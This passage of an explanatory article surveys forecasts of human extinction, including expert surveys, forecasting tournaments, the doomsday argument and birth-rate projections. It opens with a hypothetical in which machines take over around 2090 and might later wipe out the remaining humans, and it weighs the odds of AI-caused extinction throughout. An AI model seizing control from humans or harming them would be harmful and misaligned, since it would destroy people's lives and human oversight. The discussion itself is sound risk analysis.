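After displacement, though, they would have these only as long as the machines allowed it. Suppose machines take over in 2090, and each year after that there is a 0.1% chance that they wipe out the remaining humans. Leaving aside the risk from natural hazards, which is much smaller, the median date for extinction is then about 2783, nearly seven centuries after displacement. If the chance is 0.01% a year, the median is about the year 9000.

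Having several communities would improve the species' chance of survival only if their fates were separate. If each of three communities had a 50% chance of dying out within seven centuries, and those chances were independent, the species would have an 87.5% chance of surviving that long. If one AI system decided the fate of all three together, the chance would be 50%.

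## What do surveys, tournaments and prediction platforms say?

Soares, Vermeer and LeCun give their own views, but researchers have also put identical questions to hundreds or thousands of people to see how opinion varies. The groups' median probability of human extinction by 2100 ranges from about 0.4% to 6%, depending on who answered and which causes the question covered. Researchers rarely asked what year humans will die out, so most of the dates they collected are for the arrival of capable machines.

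### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, in a post co-written with the institute, sets out the forecasts on AI. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the world's population below 5,000, by each of three years. These were the medians:

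| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The 3% comes from the 29 AI experts who answered, not from all 80 experts. Some accounts leave out the superforecasters, whose figure was about an eighth as high. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, for example, gives the tournament's result as "near 3 per cent". The threshold of 5,000 makes the event slightly broader than extinction, since a catastrophe that left 4,000 survivors would count.

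The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from all causes was 0.01% by 2030, 0.3% by 2050 and 1% by 2100. The experts' median for 2100 was 6%, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the institute's announcement. The superforecasters rated AI the largest single danger, well ahead of nuclear war at 0.074% and natural causes such as asteroids at 0.0043%. Their figures for the separate causes add up to less than half of their 1% total. They may have been allowing for dangers that nobody asked about, or the gap may exist only because medians don't have to add up.

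The forecasts for earlier deadlines give a rough idea of how each group expects the danger from AI to change. Dividing the probability added in each period by the number of years gives an average yearly risk. The superforecasters' estimate rises from about 1 in 8 million before 2030 to 1 in 67,000 between 2030 and 2050, and 1 in 14,000 after that. The AI experts' estimate rises from 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 1,900, then falls to about 1 in 2,600. So the experts seem to expect a dangerous transition before 2050, while the superforecasters seem to expect a danger that arrives late or keeps growing. The comparison is loose because the median for each deadline can come from a different person.

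Neither pattern fits a constant yearly risk. With a constant risk, the superforecasters' 0.38% would imply a median extinction date about 14,000 years away, but it would be wrong to attribute that date to them.

Because the organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, they used "reciprocal scoring" for deadlines after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer. Those who predicted the others' answers best got the highest scores. The organisers also gave prizes for well-argued written explanations.

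People with high reciprocal scores, who were good at predicting other people's answers, tended to give lower risks. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, and among the top fifth of AI experts, who were only five people, it was 0.24%. If people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting the future, this is a reason to favour the lower figures. Hadshar reports some evidence of such a link for short-range forecasts, but no conclusive evidence for long-range ones. Superforecasters' higher scores may also reflect familiarity with one another, since they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. They did better than the experts because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, and were no better at predicting the experts.

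Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did not converge after arguing in teams for money, although the tournament's designers had hoped they would. The eightfold gap on AI remained after months of discussion, so it probably isn't due to one side never having heard the other's arguments.

### AI researchers' answers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on the 2023 round, which drew responses from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues.

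About half of them estimated how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the average was 16.2% and that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The other half answered one of two variants, one limited to catastrophes caused by humans' inability to control AI and the other to the next 100 years. The median for each of the three versions was either 5% or 10%.

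Newspapers tend to shorten this to "a 5% risk of extinction", but the question also covers a permanent loss of power, which is close to displacement. Someone who answered 5% might have meant 4% for losing power and 1% for everyone dying. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that nobody knows how respondents divided their answers, and that the share for literal extinction may be low because some respondents described other outcomes in their comments. The main version of the question also has no deadline, so its 5% can't be compared directly with the tournament experts' 3% by 2100.

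AI Impacts published the next round in September 2026, from answers given in December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. On the general version of the question, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. If many people choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

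The disagreement was as wide as before. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, and asks what a non-expert is supposed to do with such numbers. They at least rule out the claim that only a few outsiders take the danger seriously, since 51% of respondents across all three versions of the question gave a probability of 10% or more.

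### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The 2023 survey also shows how much the wording of a question can change a forecast date. AI Impacts randomly assigned 1,714 respondents to estimate when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another 774 to estimate when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups were asked to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

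Those dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should beat them at every occupation. The groups were random samples of the same researchers, so a difference in expertise is very unlikely to explain the 69-year gap. The gap was also over sixty years in 2016 and 2022, and it was still 56 years in the December 2024 answers (2042 and 2098).

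Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the first group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all occupations, the second group considered four particular ones, including surgeon and lorry driver, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just thought about one of the hardest jobs to automate may well give a later date than somebody thinking about "tasks" in the abstract.

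In a third method, respondents estimated how much of the progress towards human-level performance in their own field had happened since they joined it. When Grace and colleagues projected that rate forward, the median field reached human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. A journalist could therefore honestly report that AI researchers expect human-level machines within 20 years or within 100, depending on which question they cited.

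Probabilities of disaster also change with the wording of the question. Participants in the 2023 survey also divided their probability among five possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* summarises 2,704 answers, in which the average for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. That is little more than half the 16.2% average for extinction or disempowerment in answers to another question. If anything, the 9% should have been higher, because only this question assumed that such machines would arrive.

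In a separate experiment that AI Impacts describes, the tournament's researchers gave one group examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This had the largest effect, with the group giving probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than the ones people gave when asked in the usual way.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how AI Impacts frames the extinction question. AI Impacts replies that the lightning result is a single, surprising finding, and that someone who means 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures. Those are reasonable grounds for not dividing the 5% by a million. But if changing the format can have even a fraction of that effect,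 many people probably have no settled number in mind until somebody asks for one.

### Why an AGI date is not an extinction date

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduces a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. In the spring of 2026, the panel's median date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2050. The institute put the same question to superforecasters, who also saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and gave a median of 2047.

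In 2022, superforecasters thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times less likely than experts did. In 2026, they expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did. These forecasts were made four years apart and not by all the same people, but they suggest that the disagreement about extinction is mostly about what happens after AGI arrives.

AGI as the panel defines it is very different from the end of humanity. The system must be on sale and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as that professional. A company could rent such a system for office work and switch it off afterwards. The system would not need to have goals of its own, run a factory or control anything to meet the definition.

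The forecasters were predicting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, not when AGI would arrive. Forecasts of opinions are easy to confuse with forecasts of events. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its report on an earlier wave because of an error involving a similarly framed question.

Superintelligence might take decades to arrive even after machines match people at everything. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a median probability of 10% that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions within two years of that point, and 60% within thirty years. If machines reach that point in 2047, the date in the headlines, such a system is more likely than not by 2077.

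The best direct evidence is a follow-up questionnaire in which some of the tournament's participants estimated the chance of extinction if AGI arrived by 2070.

| Group | By 2100, AGI not assumed | By 2100, if AGI by 2070 | By 2200, if AGI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% | 3% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% | 7% |

The superforecasters' probability of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI, but both groups still thought humans would very likely be around in 2200. The increases are approximate because the first column refers to extinction caused by AI, with the 5,000 threshold, while the other two refer to human extinction with no cause or threshold specified.

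The 2026 panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also distinguished between powerful AI and disaster. Assuming AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, the experts gave a median probability of 10% that it would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2100. Their median was 2% if AI remained only a capable assistant.

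### One per cent for extinction, 35% for a smaller disaster

The panel's catastrophe question is nearly the same as one from the tournament, so their answers, given four years apart, can be compared. The 2026 figures below assume neither fast nor slow progress and come from insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article.

| Chance that AI causes the death of more than 10% of people within five years | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
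|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The superforecasters' figure for 2030 rose tenfold, even though less time remained, while their figure for 2100 hardly changed. The experts' figure for 2100 fell by more than half. That fall may only reflect a change in who answered, rather than a change in experts' views, because the tournament had 30 AI experts answering this question and the panel is a much larger group that the institute recruited separately.

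On Metaculus, a website where anyone can register a forecast, the user jzima (2017) asked *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* The question covers extinction from any cause, and the combined forecast of about 1,700 people was 1%. Forecasters can't be rewarded for a correct "yes", because none of them would be alive to receive the points. Hadshar lists an older Metaculus figure of 1.9% for extinction caused by AI alone. Either opinions have changed since then or the two forecasts are inconsistent, because extinction from one cause can't be more likely than extinction from any cause.

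Metaculus users gave a 35% chance that the population will fall by at least 10% in some five-year period by 2100. Together with their extinction forecast, this implies that about one such fall in 35 would end in extinction. The superforecasters in the tournament gave 9% for a catastrophe of about that size from any cause and 1% for extinction, which implies that about one in nine would end in extinction. They therefore thought such a disaster less likely than Metaculus users did, but more likely to cause extinction if it happened.

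Metaculus also asks when the last person would die if an AI catastrophe wiped out humanity before 2300. The median estimate from 71 forecasters was July 2046, and the displayed range was July 2033 to 2084. The question assumes that this catastrophe happens, so forecasters could give these dates and still think extinction from AI is very unlikely.

Some surveys use "catastrophe" for events that are much smaller still. According to IDM, 272 experts judged 18 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. That harm could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or large-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a wave of online fraud could qualify without killing anyone.

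### Who answers, and what they have already seen

The selection of the 272 experts also shows how a sample can lean towards concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of that study, defines an expert as someone with substantial knowledge or experience of identifying, assessing or addressing harms from AI. People who choose that work are more likely than other researchers to think the harms are serious. The report gives a response rate for only two of its recruitment channels, where 163 of the 826 people invited completed the survey. The other 109 experts were recruited in other ways.

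Interviews are even more selective. In September 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published conversations with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. One, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, which Palisade acknowledges. Such interviews are good evidence that some insiders are very worried, but they can't show how many.

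AI Impacts has done more than most to limit self-selection. It wrote to every author it could find from the six venues, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and paid people to take part. Still, 15% replied in 2023 and 10% in the following round. With so few replies, almost any median for the whole group is mathematically possible, so the case for trusting the survey depends on indirect evidence.

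The best of that evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part because AI frightened them, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Some known biases would lower the survey's risk estimates. For example, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply than others, and those who did reply gave higher risks. Portfolio reports that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at those venues. Nobody knows whether their answers would have raised or lowered the result.

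Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen. Metaculus displays the current forecast on the question's page, so its 1,700 forecasters do not give independent opinions. The tournament's teams discussed one another's estimates, and the 272 experts could revise their ratings after seeing their peers' reasoning. Seeing others' views can correct mistakes, but it can also pull people towards a shared figure that nobody has good grounds for. A survey's questions can also supply an anchor, for example by asking about dates 10, 20 and 50 years away.

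Published polls may now anchor people's answers too. In November 2026 Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published surveys of experts, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned experts, forecasters or polls. A researcher who consults a chatbot before filling in the next survey may therefore get an answer that blends the results of earlier surveys without showing how much their respondents disagreed.

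## Can a date be estimated without predicting technology?

The forecasts described so far all depend on predictions of what machines or gene editing will be able to do. A few researchers have tried to avoid that guesswork by reasoning from how long humans have existed, how many have lived, or how fast birth rates are falling. Their dates for extinction range from 2089 to nearly eight million years from now.

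### Gott's interval

In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), a paper in *Nature*, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott estimated how long humans will last from their age alone. The Copernican principle is the assumption that an observer's position is not special. Gott applied it to time, and Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, sets out the derivation:

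1. If the present is a random moment in the life of the species, the fraction of that life already past is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.
2. There is therefore a 95% chance that the fraction lies between 1/40 and 39/40, which leaves out 2.5% at each end.
3. If 1/40 is past, 39/40 remains, and the future is 39 times as long as the past. If 39/40 is past, the future is 1/39 as long as the past.

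This gives, with 95% confidence:

past / 39 < future < 39 × past

For a species 200,000 years old, the future is between about 5,100 and 7.8 million years. An age of 300,000 years would raise the limits to about 7,700 and 11.7 million. The same reasoning gives the chance of an end within any number of years, T:

chance of an end within T years = T / (T + past)

The chance reaches one half when T equals the past, so Gott's median for extinction is 200,000 years away.

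Gott has tested the rule on things that end sooner. On the day his paper came out, 44 plays and musicals were running in New York. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the predicted limits. Of the 312 world leaders whose time in office he could score, 295 (94.55%) left within the limits. These are good results for a rule that uses only one number, but the limits are so wide that most outcomes fall within them. Under the rule, President Clinton had between 3 and 4,953 days left in office. Gott used the constitution and the records of earlier presidents to narrow that to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton left after 2,795.

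Gott accepts that better information should replace his rule where it exists, but argues that nobody has such information for intelligent species. He also wouldn't use the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come to see it start and so aren't there at a random moment. People who expect superintelligence within a few years think the present is special in a similar way. The rule can't refute them, because using it means assuming they are wrong. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, grants the rule "a grain of truth" but denies that it has the universal predictive power Gott claims.

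### Counting people instead of years

Few people were alive in most years of human history, so a random person is much more likely than a random year to come from a crowded period. Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* therefore counts births instead of years. About 117 billion people have been born so far, and about 130 million more are born each year. With 95% confidence, the total number of people ever born will be below 20 times 117 billion, which leaves at most another 17,100 years at the present number of births per year.

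Applying Gott's formula to births instead of years puts the median date after another 117 billion births. That takes 900 years, so the median date is about 2926 instead of 200,000 years away. The principle that nobody's position is special doesn't determine whether to count years or births. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) calls birth rank, a person's place in the order of all human births, "the most natural basis" for the argument, since it is about observers. This preference is reasonable, but it shortens the median wait more than two hundredfold.

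The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed another version, usually called the doomsday argument, which starts from what someone already believes and adjusts it for birth rank, their place in the order of all human births. Suppose humanity has only two possible futures. In the short one, 200 billion people ever live, and the last is born around 2660 if births continue at today's rate. In the long one, people settle other planets and 200 trillion ever live. Suppose also that someone who considers only the dangers gives the short future a 5% chance.

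That person then considers being roughly the 117 billionth human. If everyone who ever lives is equally likely to be the one asking, the chance of having exactly that rank is 1 in 200 billion in the short future and 1 in 200 trillion in the long one. The rank is 1,000 times likelier in the short future, so by Bayes's theorem:

chance of the short future = (0.05 × 1,000) / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1) = 98%

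Leslie's own estimates are much less extreme. *The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996) puts the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5% before the argument and 40% after it. His book of the same year puts the chance of survival at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", as quoted in Times Higher Education's review *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), which implies a 30% risk. The reviewer, the engineer Ronald Bracewell, complained that Leslie listed many separate dangers and then reported what he felt inclined to say, instead of combining them by the standard actuarial method.

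Leslie's 40% is a judgement informed by the doomsday argument rather than a result calculated from its formula. Raising the risk from 5% to 40% requires the long future to have only about 13 times as many people as the short one, whereas a galactic future of the kind he describes could have thousands or millions of times as many. His figure also depends on predictions about technology, because the argument only adjusts an existing forecast, and his original 5% came from considering nuclear war, engineered diseases, pollution and intelligent computers.

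### Who counts, and whether existing is evidence

Someone using the argument must choose a *reference class*, the group from which they imagine themselves drawn at random. The class could be *Homo sapiens*, the whole genus *Homo*, or humanity "and its inheritors", as in *The Noonday Argument*. Critics object that each choice gives a different answer.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reply that the estimates differ because they answer different questions. Counting *Homo sapiens* gives an estimate for *Homo sapiens*, and counting the genus gives a longer future for the genus. They argue that the two don't conflict, provided the class is large enough to cover the question. However, the argument doesn't give a date for displacement, whether the class is *Homo sapiens* alone or includes machine successors. In the first case, the total number of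 *Homo sapiens* could stay small because everyone's descendants became a new species, without anyone dying early. In the second, the argument concerns the end of humans and machines together.

A deeper objection is that existing at all is evidence for a large population. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* makes this case using the self-indication assumption. In the example, the long future contains 1,000 times as many people, so a given person is 1,000 times likelier to exist in it. Learning one's birth rank shifts the odds back towards the short future by the same factor. The two effects cancel, so the chance of the short future stays at 5%. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated bibliography, lists a proof that the cancellation is exact.

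Defenders of the doomsday argument reply that the assumption proves too much, because it would make a philosopher almost certain, without any astronomical evidence, that the universe is crowded. *Apocalypse Now?* objects that everyone in history who reasoned this way would conclude that they lived unusually early. Gott replies instead that anyone who estimates humanity's prospects by looking at humanity is already looking at a species that exists, so the estimate includes the advantage and adding it again would count it twice.

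*Is Many Likelier than Few?* finds the arguments for the self-indication assumption flawed or, at best, inconclusive. Even if that is right, it shows only that this objection does not defeat the doomsday argument, not that the argument works.

The statistician Radford Neal avoids both assumptions in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He asks only how likely it is that somebody with all of one's memories exists somewhere. Being the 117 billionth human then shows only that at least 117 billion people will have lived, which was already known, so the forecast doesn't change. Brewer and colleagues object that his method also has the crowded-universe problem. With the starting beliefs they use, a woman who had spent her life in a cell could conclude from her own existence, with 99.9% confidence, that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable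 planets.

Their own method restores the doomsday shift but has some odd results. For example, the last survivor of a catastrophe would have to count being last as evidence that few people had lived before her. Brewer and colleagues accept this but point out that her ordinary evidence about the past would easily outweigh it. By the same reasoning, solid evidence about the dangers ahead should count for more than anyone's birth rank. These specialists still disagree about whether to adjust the estimate in the example by a factor of 1,000 or not at all, so the argument is a poor basis for a date.

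### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

The length of human history is better evidence about natural dangers. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) asked how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could have been, given that humans are still here. Their method covers asteroids, volcanoes and natural hazards nobody has identified, because any of them could have ended the species.

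"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" assumes a constant annual risk and calculates the chance that *Homo sapiens* would have survived its 200,000 years so far. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, that chance is about one in a million, so the paper treats any higher rate as almost certainly wrong. At 1 in 87,000, the chance is one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower, but this limit is less certain. Using the two million years of the genus *Homo* instead lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000.

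Only survivors can make this calculation, so the past might look safer than it was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that this selection effect barely changes the strictest limit unless early humans had almost no chance of developing science quickly. The fossil record also supports them, since *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years.

These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or fallen. For nearly all of the 200,000 years, nobody had a nuclear weapon or could alter a virus, so human survival over that time is no evidence of how dangerous those things are. The record since 1945 is far too short to set comparable limits for them, and there is no record at all for superintelligence. A median date of 2050 implies a yearly risk of 2.9%. If nuclear weapons had posed that risk every year since 1945, humans would still have had about a one-in-ten chance of reaching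 2026.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones. They cite the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their strictest limit on natural risk. They assumed the one-in-a-thousand figure, and it could be too high, since RAND found that even a full nuclear war would probably leave enough people to rebuild.

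The limit shows that natural risks can't explain the early dates. A median extinction date of 2050 requires about 400 times the maximum natural risk, and a median of 2500 requires about 20 times. Forecasting a median extinction date that early therefore means predicting what humans will do or build.

### Running the birth rate forward

Humans could also die out by having too few children. In *Human Extinction*, the demographers Swanson and Tayman (2025) compare the number of people in each five-year age group in 2019 with the number in the next older group in 2024 to find what share survived. They hold those shares fixed and project the population forward five years at a time.

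Swanson and Tayman project births using the number of children under five per adult aged 15 to 44. This ratio fell by 7.5% between 2019 and 2024, from 0.197 to 0.183, and they assume it will keep falling by 7.5% every five years indefinitely. The population would then be 7.6 billion in 2074, 2.8 billion in 2124 and 17 million in 2224, and the last person would die in 2394. By 2359, the better-known date, nobody under 65 would remain. They think the species could plausibly end around then, because nobody would be left to run hospitals or farms.

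Their date of 2089 comes from a more extreme scenario, in which births stopped everywhere in 2024. The last babies would turn 65 in 2089, when society might collapse. If it didn't, they would all be dead by 2134. Births did not stop, so this is a calculation based on how long people live and not a forecast.

The table shows how much the estimate depends on the ratio continuing to fall. The last three rows combine Swanson and Tayman's survival rates with other assumptions about births.

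| Assumption about births | Extinction |
|---|---|
| None after 2024, with social collapse | 2089 |
| None after 2024 | 2134 |
| Ratio falls 7.5% every five years for ever, with social collapse | 2359 |
| The same, without collapse | 2394 |
| The same, using United Nations data | 2430 |
| Ratio falls twice more, then stays level | About the year 8700 |
| Ratio falls once more, then stays level | About the year 41,000 |
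| Ratio stays at its 2024 level | Never |

At the 2024 ratio, each generation is about 6% larger than the last. If the ratio fell once more and then held steady, each generation would be 1.6% smaller than the last, and the population would take some 39,000 years to shrink to one person. For extinction in 2394, the ratio has to keep falling long after that, to below 0.05 by 2109, which is equivalent to roughly 0.6 children per woman worldwide. Swanson and Tayman extrapolate the decline from the change over a single five-year period that includes the Covid pandemic. They acknowledge that their projection doesn't account for uncertainty, but call a lasting recovery in birth rates improbable.

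Fertility is falling, possibly faster than official projections allow. 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026) reports a paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who expect world population to peak at 9 billion in 2056. In 2024 the United Nations projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. An early peak is still a long way from extinction. Even the United Nations' low-birth scenario, which Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026) describes, leaves 7 billion people in 2100.

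Extinction also requires every group to follow the trend. If one community of a million people kept growing by 1% a year, it would have about 40 million members by 2394, whatever everyone else did. The method does not forecast technology, but it does assume that nothing invented in the next 370 years will affect how long people live or how they have children.

The palaeontologist Henry Gee expects extinction within 10,000 years, according to Swanson and Tayman, who cite his 2025 book. His reasons include falling birth rates, climate change, dependence on a few crops and the disappearance of every other human species. In Scientific American's *Humans Are Doomed to Go Extinct*, he also says that humans have very little genetic variation and may carry an "extinction debt", meaning that damage already done to their habitat will eventually cause their extinction. He gives no date or calculation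 in that article.

Gee also relies on the incorrect claim that births are well below deaths in most countries. dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* reports, from United Nations figures, that the population has begun to shrink in 63 countries and territories and will probably grow until at least 2054 in 126. His estimate of 10,000 years is best read as a palaeontologist's judgement that humans won't last as long as a typical mammal.

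### 2050 or 2500

These methods give very different chances that humans will be extinct by each date. The birth-count row assumes 130 million births a year, and the natural-hazard row uses the strictest limit.

| Method | Extinct by 2050 | Extinct by 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule, counting years | 0.012% | 0.24% |
| Gott's rule, counting births | 2.6% | 34% |
| Natural hazards | At most 0.17% | At most 3.3% |
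| Swanson and Tayman's falling ratio | No | Yes, in 2394 |

Extinction by 2050 is not likely under any of these estimates. It is likely by 2500 only under the demographic projection, and only if birth rates do not level off.

Birth rank is only weak evidence about whether humans will die out in 2050 or 2500. If they died out in 2050, about 120 billion people would ever have lived, compared with 179 billion if they died out in 2500. Even if the doomsday argument is sound, someone who thought the two dates equally likely would move only to about 60:40 in favour of 2050. The argument changes the odds a lot only when one possible future has vastly more people than the other.

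The figures are more useful as a starting point, to which a forecaster adds evidence about technology. To raise the chance of extinction by 2050 from 2.6% to 50%, the forecaster needs evidence that is nearly 40 times as likely if humans die out by then as if they don't. Reaching 50% for 2500 takes evidence only about twice as likely. But a forecaster who starts from Gott's count of years needs evidence more than 8,000 times as likely for 2050 and about 420 times as likely for 2500, so the choice of starting point can matter as much as the evidence.

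## How accurate have forecasts of this kind been?

All the extinction dates that forecasters now give are in the future, so nobody can say yet who was right. The closest thing to a track record is the history of predictions about thinking machines, since most forecasts of early extinction depend on such machines. People have been predicting them since the 1950s, and some of the predicted dates have passed.

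### Always about twenty years away

People who follow AI often joke that human-level machines are always twenty years off. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, checked this against 257 predictions that two researchers had gathered from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities. Armstrong converted each date to a single year, using the midpoint for ranges.

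The joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away had some truth in it. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as coming from experts, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala call the clustering weak evidence that forecasters habitually choose such dates. One common explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to prove the prediction wrong during the researcher's career.

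Clustering doesn't make the predictions false, though. The median year in the collection was 2030, so at least half of the predicted dates were still in the future in 2026. The single years Armstrong assigned to predictions are also rough. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that his method could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although people probably mean nearly the same thing by them.

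Armstrong and Sotala also made a more damaging claim, based on a spreadsheet error, that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" meant roughly that the person relied on expert intuition without giving other reasons. Moravec, Kurzweil and three others therefore counted as experts on some occasions and as non-experts on others. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

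Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what each forecaster worked on. The table combines his percentages with the medians that AI Impacts calculated for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median year, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
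| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

Each median comes from only 6 to 16 predictions, but people who worked on AGI gave much earlier dates than other AI researchers. People who think AGI is close have a good reason to work on it, so this group would lean towards early dates even if its members had no special insight.

Early dates are also more exciting to publish. When AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar people, the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. AI Impacts considers this lean towards early dates the only substantial bias it has plausible evidence for. Overall, it guesses that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative.

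If forecasters respond to evidence, the wait they predict should shrink as the event comes nearer. In the old collection, people writing before and after 2000 predicted similar waits. This is a weak test, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* adds that the few predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic, but that respondents to a larger survey from the early period were not.

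Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, the forecast date for machines that beat people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes. The expected wait fell from 38 years to 24 in a single year, which a fixed habit of saying "twenty years" can't explain. However, the new wait was in the same range as many of the failed predictions, and so was the wait forecast in the next round.

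### Just in time for the predictor

Another suspicion is that people expect great changes just before their own death, in time to benefit. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had reportedly collected public predictions of when people would copy their minds into computers, and found that the dates matched the years the predictors would turn 70. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, she didn't keep the data, so nobody can check her result.

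Predictions of human-level AI mostly don't fit the claim that people expect such events near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts compared predictors' ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If everyone expected AI at the end of an 80-year life, a 40-year-old would predict a wait of 40 years and a 70-year-old a wait of 10, so age and predicted wait would have a very strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero. Both checks used versions of the same collection of predictions, so they aren't independent.

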